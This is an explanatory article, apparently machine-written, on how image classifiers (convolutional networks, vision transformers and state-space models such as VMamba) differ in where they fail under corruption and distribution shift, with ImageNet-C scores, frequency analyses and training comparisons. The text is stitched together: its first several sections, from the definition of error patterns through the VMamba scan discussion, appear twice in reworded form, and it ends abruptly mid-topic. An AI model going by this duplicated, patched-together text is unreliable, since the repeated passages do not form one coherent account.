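# Comparing image classifiers by where they fail under corruption and distribution shift

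## What an error pattern is and why accuracy hides it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures on which its answer matches the label that people gave the picture. A classifier's error pattern is the way its errors spread over images, classes, kinds of damage or parts of the picture. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different error patterns, because accuracy reflects only the number of errors.

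Most experiments on error patterns start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual version as having 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images. Researchers train on those images and test on 50,000 others. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images of the same sort as the training images. The main types of network now have similar clean accuracy, so it gives little basis for choosing between them. *VMamba* (2024) lists 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, 81.3% for Swin-T and 82.6% for VMamba-T, three networks of about the same size but different design.

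### How information crosses the image

The three networks belong to three architecture families, which differ mainly in how one part of an image influences the processing of another.

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. Within one layer, each point exchanges information only with its neighbours, so information from distant parts of the image is combined only in later layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) measured the area of the input that influences each point in a ResNet, the standard CNN of the past decade, and found that this area starts small and grows gradually. Small filters respond well to edges and texture, which suggests that fine-grained damage should reduce a CNN's accuracy most. There is some evidence for this. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) reports that ResNet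 is vulnerable to high-frequency noise, which changes from one pixel to the next, and *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that CNNs depend more on fine texture than transformers do.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches, each with a code for its position. In an operation called attention, the network replaces each patch's description with a weighted mix of the descriptions of all the patches, and it computes the weights from the patches' contents. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other in the first layer. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* classes attention as a filter that weakens fine detail, and reports that ViT is vulnerable to low-frequency noise, which varies gradually across the image. Transformers vary in these properties, depending on their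 training data and design. Raghu and colleagues found that the early layers of large ViTs combined local and global attention after training on 300 million images, but did not learn to attend locally when trained only on ImageNet. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that newer designs, including Swin, which confines attention to small windows that shift between layers, recover much of the fine detail that the original ViT loses.

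State-space vision models are the newest family. A network such as VMamba treats the patches as a sequence and carries a running state along it:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the description of the current patch, $h_t$ is the running state, $y_t$ is the output, and the other letters are matrices, which the network adjusts to its input as it goes. If we hold the matrices fixed and substitute the first equation into itself, we get

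$$y_t = C\bar{B}x_t + C\bar{A}\bar{B}x_{t-1} + C\bar{A}^2\bar{B}x_{t-2} + \dots$$

so a patch $k$ steps back reaches the current one only after $k$ multiplications by $\bar{A}$. A picture has no natural reading order, so VMamba scans it along four routes, down and up, left to right and right to left, and merges the results.

Du, Li and Xu (2024) predicted in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* that this design would let small errors accumulate along the scan. They compared setting whole patches to zero with setting the same number of pixels to zero across the image. The scattered damage, which touches every step of the scan, lowered VMamba's accuracy by up to 30 to 40 points more, and they attributed this to accumulation. I would not rely on that explanation, because Swin carries no running state and yet had an even larger gap, doing better than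 VMamba on whole patches and worse on scattered pixels.

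## What an error pattern is and why accuracy hides it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures on which its label matches the one people gave. A classifier's error pattern is how its errors are distributed over images, classes, kinds of damage or parts of the picture. Accuracy measures only what share of pictures the classifier gets right, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different error patterns.

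Most experiments on error patterns start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual version has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). Researchers train on those images and commonly test on 50,000 others. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images of the same sort as the training images. The main types of network can have such similar clean accuracy that it gives little basis for choosing between them. *VMamba* (2024) lists three networks of about the same size but different design: ConvNeXt-T at 82.1%, Swin-T at 81.3% and VMamba-T at 82.6%.

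### How information crosses the image

These three networks belong to three architecture families, which differ mainly in how one part of an image influences the processing of another.

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from distant parts of the image is combined only in later layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) measured how large an area of the input influences each point in a ResNet, a standard CNN, and found that this area starts small and grows gradually through the layers. Small filters pick up edges and texture, so we might expect fine-grained damage to hurt a CNN most. There is some evidence for this. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) found that ResNet is vulnerable to high-frequency noise,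 which changes from one pixel to the next, and *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that CNNs depend more on fine texture than transformers do.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and gives each one a code for its position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An operation called attention then mixes information from all the patches into the description of each one, with weights computed from the patches' contents. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other in the first layer. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* classes attention as a smoothing filter, which weakens fine detail, and reports that ViT is vulnerable to low-frequency noise, which varies gradually across the image.

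However, transformers differ in how they process images, depending on their training data and design. Raghu and colleagues found that the early layers of large ViTs attended both locally and globally after training on 300 million images, but did not learn to attend locally when trained only on ImageNet. Swin, a later design, confines attention to small windows that shift between layers, and *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found Swin more accurate than the original ViT on the fine detail of images.

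State-space vision models are the newest of the three families. A network such as VMamba treats the patches as a sequence and carries a running state along it:

$$h_t = \bar{A}h_{t-1} + \bar{B}x_t, \qquad y_t = Ch_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the description of the current patch, $h_t$ is the running state, $y_t$ is the output, and the other letters are matrices, which the network adjusts to its input as it goes. For fixed matrices, substituting the first equation into itself gives

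$$y_t = C\bar{B}x_t + C\bar{A}\bar{B}x_{t-1} + C\bar{A}^2\bar{B}x_{t-2} + \dots$$

so a patch $k$ steps back reaches the current output only after $k$ multiplications by $\bar{A}$. A picture has no natural reading order, so VMamba scans it along four routes (down, up, left to right, right to left) and merges the results.

Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, argued from this design that small errors should accumulate along the scan. They compared zeroing whole patches with zeroing the same number of pixels scattered over the image, which affects every step of the scan. At worst, the scattered damage lowered VMamba's accuracy by some 30 to 40 points more than the patch damage did. Accumulation along the scan could contribute to this gap but cannot fully explain it, because the gap was even larger for Swin, which has no running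 state. Swin did better than VMamba on whole patches and worse on scattered pixels.

Studies conflict on whether shuffling an image's patches hurts VMamba or Swin more. Du and colleagues found that it hurt VMamba more. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024), which used a later release of VMamba, concluded that it hurt Swin more, but its figures are mixed. VMamba-T leads Swin-T by a point or less with the image in up to 32 pieces, then falls ten points behind at 256.

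How a network is trained also matters. *CLIMP* (2026) trained networks on images paired with text, and its state-space models scored on average two points higher than the best transformer under changed test conditions. In *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025), which trained networks without labels, the transformer did best. A network's architecture can therefore give a reason to expect a certain weakness, but only a test can show whether the network has it.

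### Damaged images and different images

A corruption is a degradation of an image, such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged. Severity is the strength of the corruption, which experimenters usually set in steps. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) made this way of testing standard, with 15 types of corruption at five severities each.

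Distribution shift is a broader term than corruption and covers any systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Images that differ in this way are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Some shifts are synthetic, as when a program adds fog to a test photograph. The experimenter then has two copies that differ only in the fog and can attribute a new error to it. Natural shifts don't provide such matched pairs. ImageNetV2 consists of new photographs of the original ImageNet classes, ImageNet-R consists of drawings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A includes objects in odd settings or poses. A drawing of a dog differs from a photograph of one in texture, colour, outline and background, so an error on it has many possible causes.

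Doing well under one shift also doesn't guarantee doing well under another. Du and colleagues compared VMamba-B with Swin-B, which are 0.3 points apart in clean accuracy. VMamba-B scored higher on the renditions in ImageNet-R (49.4% against 46.4%) but slightly lower on ImageNet-A (35.4% against 36.0%).

A peripheral cue is information outside the labelled object that correlates with the label, such as the background or the things that usually accompany the object. If most photographs of some dog breed show an owner holding the dog, a classifier can learn to treat a person in the picture as evidence for the breed. Using this cue raises accuracy on clean test images, but it can cause errors under a shift to images of the dog alone or of people holding cats.

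### Two models, 70% each

Suppose models A and B each label the same 100 images, and each gets 70 right. Here are two ways that could happen.

| | Same 30 misses | Only 5 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 45 |
| Only A right | 0 | 25 |
| Only B right | 0 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 5 |

Both columns give 70% for A and 70% for B, so no amount of staring at the two accuracies will tell them apart.

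The difference is large for someone who runs both models. If they miss the same 30 images, B is never right where A is wrong. Comparing their labels may not even reveal an error, because both could return the same wrong label on all 30. If they share only five misses, at least one model is right on 95 images. Nobody knows in advance which model to believe, so 95 is the most that choosing between their labels could get right. A simple way to get part of that benefit is to accept a label when the models agree and send the other images to a person. They would agree on 45 to 50 images, and at least 90% of those labels would be correct, but a person would have to check half the images or more.

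If two models each missed 30% of images and their errors were independent, they would share about 9 misses per 100 images (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). Sharing 5 misses is therefore less overlap than expected by chance, and sharing 30 is far more. Error consistency, a score defined in a later section, corrects for this chance overlap.

Real models with the same accuracy can also differ in how well they handle corruption. On a set of 5,000 ImageNet images, Malik and colleagues measured 97.24% accuracy for both ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. When they zeroed half of the image patches at random, ConvNeXt-T fell to 70% and Swin-T only to 91%. ResNet-50, at 96.7% on the intact images, fell to 2.4%.

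### Dividing up the errors

Experimenters split errors in four ways. The simplest is by corruption type. They apply noise, blur, fog and other corruptions separately and compare the error rates. An average over types can hide a sharp drop in performance on some of them. *Family Matters* (2025) plotted errors by type for seven architectures that kept adapting during the test. The ConvNeXt networks fell to near-chance performance from defocus blur onward under one version of the adaptation procedure, but not under another.

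Errors can also be divided by image region. The experimenter corrupts the foreground (the pixels inside the labelled object's outline) and the background (all other pixels) separately, then compares the drops in accuracy. Relative foreground sensitivity expresses this comparison as a single score.

Errors also depend on what varies in the image, such as the object's size, position or pose. Malik and colleagues tested 16 models on pictures with edited objects and backgrounds. All 16 lost more accuracy when the object was moved to a random position than when it was given a random background. Different architectures can therefore share an error pattern, which is easy to overlook in studies that look for differences between them.

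Finally, one can compare two classifiers image by image, as in the invented example. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) add that models can differ both in which images they misclassify and in what they mistake them for. For example, two models may both misclassify a car, but one calls it a truck and the other calls it a dog.

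### From damage to reliance

Using these patterns to explain a model relies on the inference that if damaging a feature worsens the model's performance, the model probably used that feature. For example, suppose a model correctly labels the breed in the photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. If covering the owner changes the label to a wrong breed, the owner was probably part of the evidence the model used. The image-by-image comparison also relies on this inference when it is used to explain why two models misclassify different pictures.

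The weak point is that covering the owner also adds a black shape, which may disturb how the network processes the dog. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in ResNet-50. As the researchers blacked out more patches, the network's predictions shifted towards maze, crossword puzzle and carton, classes that resemble the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and with a quarter of the image masked they were mostly unrelated to the picture. Someone who ignored the effect of the black squares would conclude that the network relies on nearly every patch.

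In the same study, a small ViT's predictions mostly stayed the same, but Jain and colleagues masked the two networks differently. They left patches out for the ViT, because a transformer can run on a subset of its patches, whereas a CNN needs a complete rectangle of pixels. When they retrained ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches removed, its predictions became much more stable under masking. This effect of training is relevant to ResNet-50's 2.4% above, which convolution alone cannot explain, because ConvNeXt-T is also a convolutional network and kept 70% under the same damage.

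Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built a control for a related problem inside networks, where researchers remove a block and treat the lost accuracy as the block's contribution. They compared each removal with a scrambled disturbance of the same size at the same place. In a small ViT, removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled disturbance did, so the block's content mattered. In MambaVision-T, a hybrid of state-space and attention blocks, the average difference was close to zero, so most of the damage reflected where the disturbance was applied.

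But in the same experiments, removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone, because the remaining blocks had compensated for each missing one. Image features can presumably substitute for each other in the same way. A classifier that can recognise a dog from its head or from its paws may lose no accuracy when only one is hidden, but this doesn't mean that it uses neither.

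## Errors by type of corruption: ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying their 15 corruption types, at five severities each, to ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, which produced 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups. The percentages below are error rates for AlexNet, an early CNN, averaged over the five severities.

| Group | Corruption types and AlexNet's error |
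|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
| Blur | defocus 82.0%, glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG 60.7% |

Most ImageNet-C corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, shot noise comes from light arriving in discrete particles, and bit errors can cause impulse noise, which appears as stray coloured pixels. Glass blur imitates frosted glass, and elastic distortion stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Where possible, the programs that apply the corruptions vary them between photographs, for example by generating different fog for each one.

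Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on foggy images may do well on fog and still fail on corruptions that were not in its training data. They supplied four additional corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

### Corruption error and its mean

An error rate of 60% would be good under impulse noise, where AlexNet gets 92.3% wrong, and poor under changed brightness, where it gets 56.5% wrong. To put the types on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each type by AlexNet's errors on the same type. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error (CE) is

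$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs, and lower is better. Researchers usually multiply these scores by 100, so AlexNet scores 100.

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any image, damaged or not. Relative CE removes this advantage by subtracting each model's error on clean images:

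$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Its average over the types is the relative mCE.

Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 and AlexNet has an average error of 88.6%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of the noisy images. On clean images, the error rates are 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. Noise therefore raises ResNet-50's error rate by 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1 points, which gives a relative CE of 100 × 47.0 / 45.1 = 104. ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error rate rises slightly more when noise is added.

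The choice of reference model affects the average because it sets how much each corruption type counts, though Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any model could replace AlexNet. Getting one more image in a hundred right lowers the CE by 1.8 on brightness but only by 1.1 on impulse noise. Relative CE is even more sensitive to the reference. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points, so SqueezeNet, a small network whose error rises by about 39 points, gets a relative CE of 229.

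### From AlexNet to ResNet

The main finding of 2019 was that years of better architectures had lowered mCE without lowering relative mCE.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |

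Averaged over the 15 corruption types, AlexNet's error rate is about 79% and ResNet-50's is about 61%, a drop of 18 points. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate is also lower by nearly 20 points, so nearly all of its improvement on ImageNet-C could simply come from its being a better classifier overall.

The last two rows are an exception. DenseNet and ResNeXt are CNNs that combine more features from different layers or parallel paths. DenseNet-121 is slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones. Architecture can therefore affect corruption robustness separately from clean accuracy, and so can training. Adding ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles to the training set lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, nearly as much as switching to ResNeXt-50 did.

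ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105 also covers a wide range, from 62 on brightness to 146 on elastic distortion.

### Equal means, opposite profiles

Because mCE is an average, it can be the same for two models with quite different weaknesses. Suppose two models have these average CEs in each group:

| | Noise (3 types) | Blur (4) | Weather (4) | Digital (4) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 73.3 |
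| Model B | 60 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 73.3 |

Model A would be a poor choice for a camera that works in the dark, and Model B for one on a moving vehicle.

Real networks can also have nearly the same mCE but very different accuracy on individual corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained one architecture in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images gave an mCE of 98, compared with 100 for the ordinarily trained network used as the reference. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% under impulse noise and fell from 82% to 57% under contrast changes.

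### Noise, blur and fine detail

Yin and colleagues explained this trade-off in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. They subtracted each clean image from its corrupted copy and measured the frequencies in the difference to find which ones the corruption affects.

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise adds equal amounts at every frequency, so it swamps the weak high frequencies first. Most blurs remove high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones. If networks differ in how much they depend on fine detail, they should differ in which corruptions they can handle.

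To test this, Yin and colleagues changed how much fine detail a ResNet-50 used. They trained one version on noisy images and another with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. Two others had a filter in front, one removing fine detail and the other coarse detail. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with corruption results averaged over severities.

| | Ordinary | Noise in training | Fine detail removed | Coarse detail removed | AutoAugment |
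|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 54.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

Removing fine detail helped with noise and both blurs but hurt with fog and contrast. Removing coarse detail did the reverse. This makes sense because a network that relies on fine detail has trouble both when noise adds false detail and when blur removes real detail. The frequency account therefore predicts that networks weak on noise will also be weak on blur, and that they will differ from networks weak on fog and contrast. It does not explain a pair like Model A and Model B, where one is weak on noise and the other on blur. Such a pair would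 have to differ in something else, such as how well each network averages out random pixels.

The account has other limits. AutoAugment improved results in every row of the table, so a network can get better on noise without getting worse on fog. Yin and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on artificial noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, when it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggested that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because much of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies.

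All of these experiments varied the training and kept the architecture fixed. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim compared architectures. They measured the high frequencies in the feature maps that a network passes from layer to layer. A ViT's attention layers almost always weakened these frequencies, except near the start of the network. The layers between the attention layers, which process each patch separately, strengthened the high frequencies, and so did ResNet's convolutions. Park and Kim then added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time to the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. ResNet proved vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise.

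*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) goes further and argues mathematically that a ViT must lose fine detail with depth, because the parts other than attention amplify all frequencies alike and so only slow the smoothing. This is hard to reconcile with Park and Kim's measurements, in which the layers between attention layers restored high frequencies. However, the argument relies on upper bounds that a trained network may never come close to.

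More recent figures also make me doubt that the choice between attention and convolution determines how much a network depends on fine detail. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) scored networks on images without their high frequencies. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, scored 0.735 and Swin-L, a transformer, scored 0.720, while the smallest Swin scored 0.623, about the same as ResNet-152 at 0.618. The gap between the large and small Swin was bigger than the gap between the two large networks. This weakens the general finding of *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* that CNNs depend more on fine detail than transformers do.

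### ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, Swin, VMamba and MambaVision

Malik and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the three architecture families by corruption type. They tested 16 networks on the 15 standard types and the four extra ones, using 5,000 ImageNet images. They divided each network's errors by ResNet-50's instead of AlexNet's, so a score of 100 means as many errors as ResNet-50, and the scores are not comparable with the 2019 scores. The table shows the size S networks, which have clean accuracies between 81.4% and 83.5%.

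| | ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | Swin-S | VMamba-S | MambaVision-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 51 | 67 | 60 | 38 | 110 |
| Impulse noise | 45 | 61 | 49 | 32 | 84 |
| Defocus blur | 78 | 71 | 67 | 72 | 72 |
| Glass blur | 85 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 90 |
| Motion blur | 56 | 59 | 50 | 55 | 59 |
| Snow | 49 | 61 | 39 | 46 | 49 |
| Fog | 86 | 120 | 87 | 65 | 46 |
| Contrast | 30 | 186 | 42 | 30 | 35 |
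| Pixelation | 72 | 27 | 101 | 66 | 67 |
| JPEG | 60 | 79 | 88 | 66 | 70 |
| Mean of all 19 | 59.5 | 79.3 | 63.0 | 53.1 | 67.3 |

VMamba-S has the best mean and a clear lead on noise. Swin-S leads on snow, defocus blur and motion blur, MambaVision-S on fog, ConvNeXt-S on JPEG compression and ViT-S on pixelation. The networks' scores differ much more on noise than on blur, ranging from 38 to 110 on Gaussian noise but only from 85 to 90 on glass blur.

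MambaVision-S's 19 scores average 67.3, which puts it fourth of the five S networks. Malik and colleagues print an mCE of 50.5 for it and conclude that it is well ahead of the others. The printed means for the other two MambaVision sizes are also too low. T is listed at 66.6 but its scores average 73.5, and B is listed at 49.6 but its scores average 60.4. I also recalculated the means for ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S, VMamba-T and VMamba-S, and they agree with the printed ones.

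With the corrected mean, ConvNeXt-T and MambaVision-S have nearly equal averages in the same data, 67.6 and 67.3, but opposite profiles. ConvNeXt-T scores 52 on Gaussian noise and 114 on fog, while MambaVision-S scores 110 on Gaussian noise and 46 on fog.

Some of these strengths and weaknesses hold at all three sizes, which makes them less likely to be accidents of one trained network. MambaVision always has the lowest score on fog, Swin has the highest on JPEG compression, and ViT does best on pixelation and worst on contrast. The leader on Gaussian noise changes with size, from ConvNeXt at T to VMamba at S and ViT at B. ViT-B also has the best mean of all 16 networks, 42.3, but Malik and colleagues point out that it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than ImageNet. Even so, its score on contrast is 103, while the other B networks score between 28 and 42.

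The frequency account fits some of these results. Compared with ResNet-50, ViT-S makes fewer errors on noise and more on fog and contrast, as expected of a network that smooths away fine detail. MambaVision-S shows the opposite pattern, doing badly on Gaussian noise but leading by a wide margin on fog. However, layer type is a poor predictor of these errors, since ConvNeXt-S is a CNN but handles noise better than ViT-S, and MambaVision contains attention layers but still does badly on noise. The networks also had different training recipes, so the table can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

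The largest scores are high partly because ResNet-50, the baseline, had a low error rate. ViT-T, the smallest ViT, scores 426 on contrast. Since no network can get more than 100% of images wrong, ResNet-50's average error on contrast must have been at most 23.5%. ViT-S's score of 186 on contrast therefore corresponds to an error rate of at most 44%. In the 2019 test, ResNet-50's error on contrast was about 61%, so Malik and colleagues must have used easier images, a better-trained ResNet-50, or both.

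### Missing patches and shuffled patches

Malik and colleagues repeated their patch-zeroing test with smaller blocks, which shows how much the shape of the damage matters. The figures are accuracy with half of the image zeroed.

| Block size in pixels | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | VMamba-T | MambaVision-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.4% | 70.1% | 91.1% | 86.5% | 61.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.6% | 23.9% | 85.4% | 43.1% | 13.7% |
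| 4 × 4 | 1.5% | 5.2% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| 1 × 1 | 11.9% | 26.1% | 18.8% | 32.6% | 18.6% |

Swin-T is far ahead when the missing blocks are at least four pixels wide, but it falls behind both VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T when the same number of missing pixels are scattered individually. Du and colleagues found the same contrast between patches and pixels for Swin and VMamba. Scattered missing pixels resemble impulse noise, on which Swin-T also does worse, with a score of 64 against 45 for VMamba-T and 47 for ConvNeXt-T. A claim that an architecture is robust to missing information therefore needs to state the size of the missing regions.

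Shuffling pieces of an image destroys its layout but leaves the content of each piece intact. With 64 shuffled pieces, Swin-T keeps 76.6% accuracy, VMamba-T 73.7%, MambaVision-T 63.6%, ConvNeXt-T 63.3% and ViT-S 45.2%. ViT-S's large drop is consistent with dependence on the overall shape of objects. But ResNet-50, which is thought to depend on texture, keeps only 10.9%, even though each piece still has its texture. Shuffling also creates sharp false edges between the pieces, which may explain ResNet-50's low accuracy.

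### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover more networks or other kinds of images, but usually in less detail. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained models by accuracy on ImageNet, then ranked them again after adding Gaussian noise to the images. Models with large filters and small input images tended to move up. A change in rank is a crude measure because a model that starts near the top has little room to rise. The models also differed in their training.

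*uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine architectures on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters, with mCE scaled so that VGG16-BN, an older CNN, scored 1.00. ConvNeXt had the lowest mCE at 0.75, followed by Swin at 0.83. MnasNet and ShuffleNet scored 1.85 and 1.55, although both had clean accuracy above 97%. Handwriting has little background or texture, so the ranking may not hold for photographs.

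*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) is more informative about error profiles. It compares DeiT-S, a ViT, with a transformer that selects which patches to process, loosely modelled on human vision. At the highest severity, the new design is more accurate on Gaussian noise (18.2% against 16.1%) and brightness (69.3% against 65.5%), but less accurate on defocus blur (20.9% against 25.9%) and contrast (14.6% against 19.5%). These figures contradict the paper's claim that the new design has a consistent advantage at all severities. They also show a small but real case of one network doing better on noise and another on blur, which the frequency account does not predict. At the lowest severity the new design leads on defocus blur too, so an average over severities would hide the reversal.

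I don't think the collapse of the ConvNeXt networks in *Family Matters* is evidence that ConvNeXt is weak on blur, because damage that built up during adaptation would produce the same curve. The corruptions came one after another, with defocus blur fourth, after the three kinds of noise. The networks did not recover even on brightness, one of the mildest types.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Tu and colleagues tested 84 CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, on ten types of corruption. The architecture of the image network strongly affected how sensitive a model was to blur. CLIP's training images come from the web and probably include many that are blurred, foggy or compressed, so ImageNet-C may not be much of a distribution shift for these models.

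## Convolutional networks against transformers when training is matched

Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether attention or convolution makes image classifiers more robust to corruption when training is matched. Early papers favoured transformers, but later ones attributed much of the transformers' lead to training data, training recipes and design details other than attention.

### The case for transformers in 2021

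In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues compared three sizes of ViT, with 86 to 632 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with five ResNets of 23 to 965 million. They first trained each network on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million images) or JFT-300M (300 million images), which is called pretraining. They then trained all of the networks on ImageNet, which is called fine-tuning.

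Whether ViTs or ResNets were more robust depended on the amount of pretraining data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs were less accurate on ImageNet-C than ResNets of similar size, and larger ViTs did no better than small ones. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k made most ViTs more robust, and after pretraining on JFT-300M they beat the ResNets on most corruptions. Results on the renditions in ImageNet-R showed the same pattern. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also observed that models that were more accurate on clean images were generally more accurate on corrupted ones. Much of the ViTs' lead after JFT-300M may therefore come from better classification overall.

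Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, tested 20 ready-made networks: four CNNs, 14 transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. They averaged ImageNet-C errors over severities 2 and 5 only, and did not divide them by AlexNet's.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Error under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.0% | 65.5% |
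| MLP-Mixer-B | 60 | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 75.7% | 58.6% |
| DeiT-Ti | 5 | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 81.8% | 42.3% |
| Swin-T | 28 | 80.9% | 50.7% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 85.9% | 34.6% |

All 14 transformers made fewer errors than the best CNN, and Morrison and colleagues concluded that transformers are inherently more robust. The comparison does not show this, because it does not separate the effect of architecture from that of the training recipe. DeiT is the ViT architecture trained with a different recipe, which relies on strong augmentation. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same number of parameters, yet their errors differ by 16 points, more than twice the 7 points between ViT-B and ResNet-50. The recipe may also explain why DeiT-Ti beats ResNet-50 under corruption with a fifth of the parameters and lower clean accuracy.

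### One recipe for both

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50 with the similarly sized transformer DeiT-S. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and clean accuracy was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. DeiT-S was still 9.0 points better on ImageNet-A, 9.9 on ImageNet-C and 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in photographs but removes their original textures.

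The two recipes still differed in augmentation and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Bai and colleagues reported that changing such settings had only small effects on these tests, and attributed the transformer's lead to its attention-like architecture.

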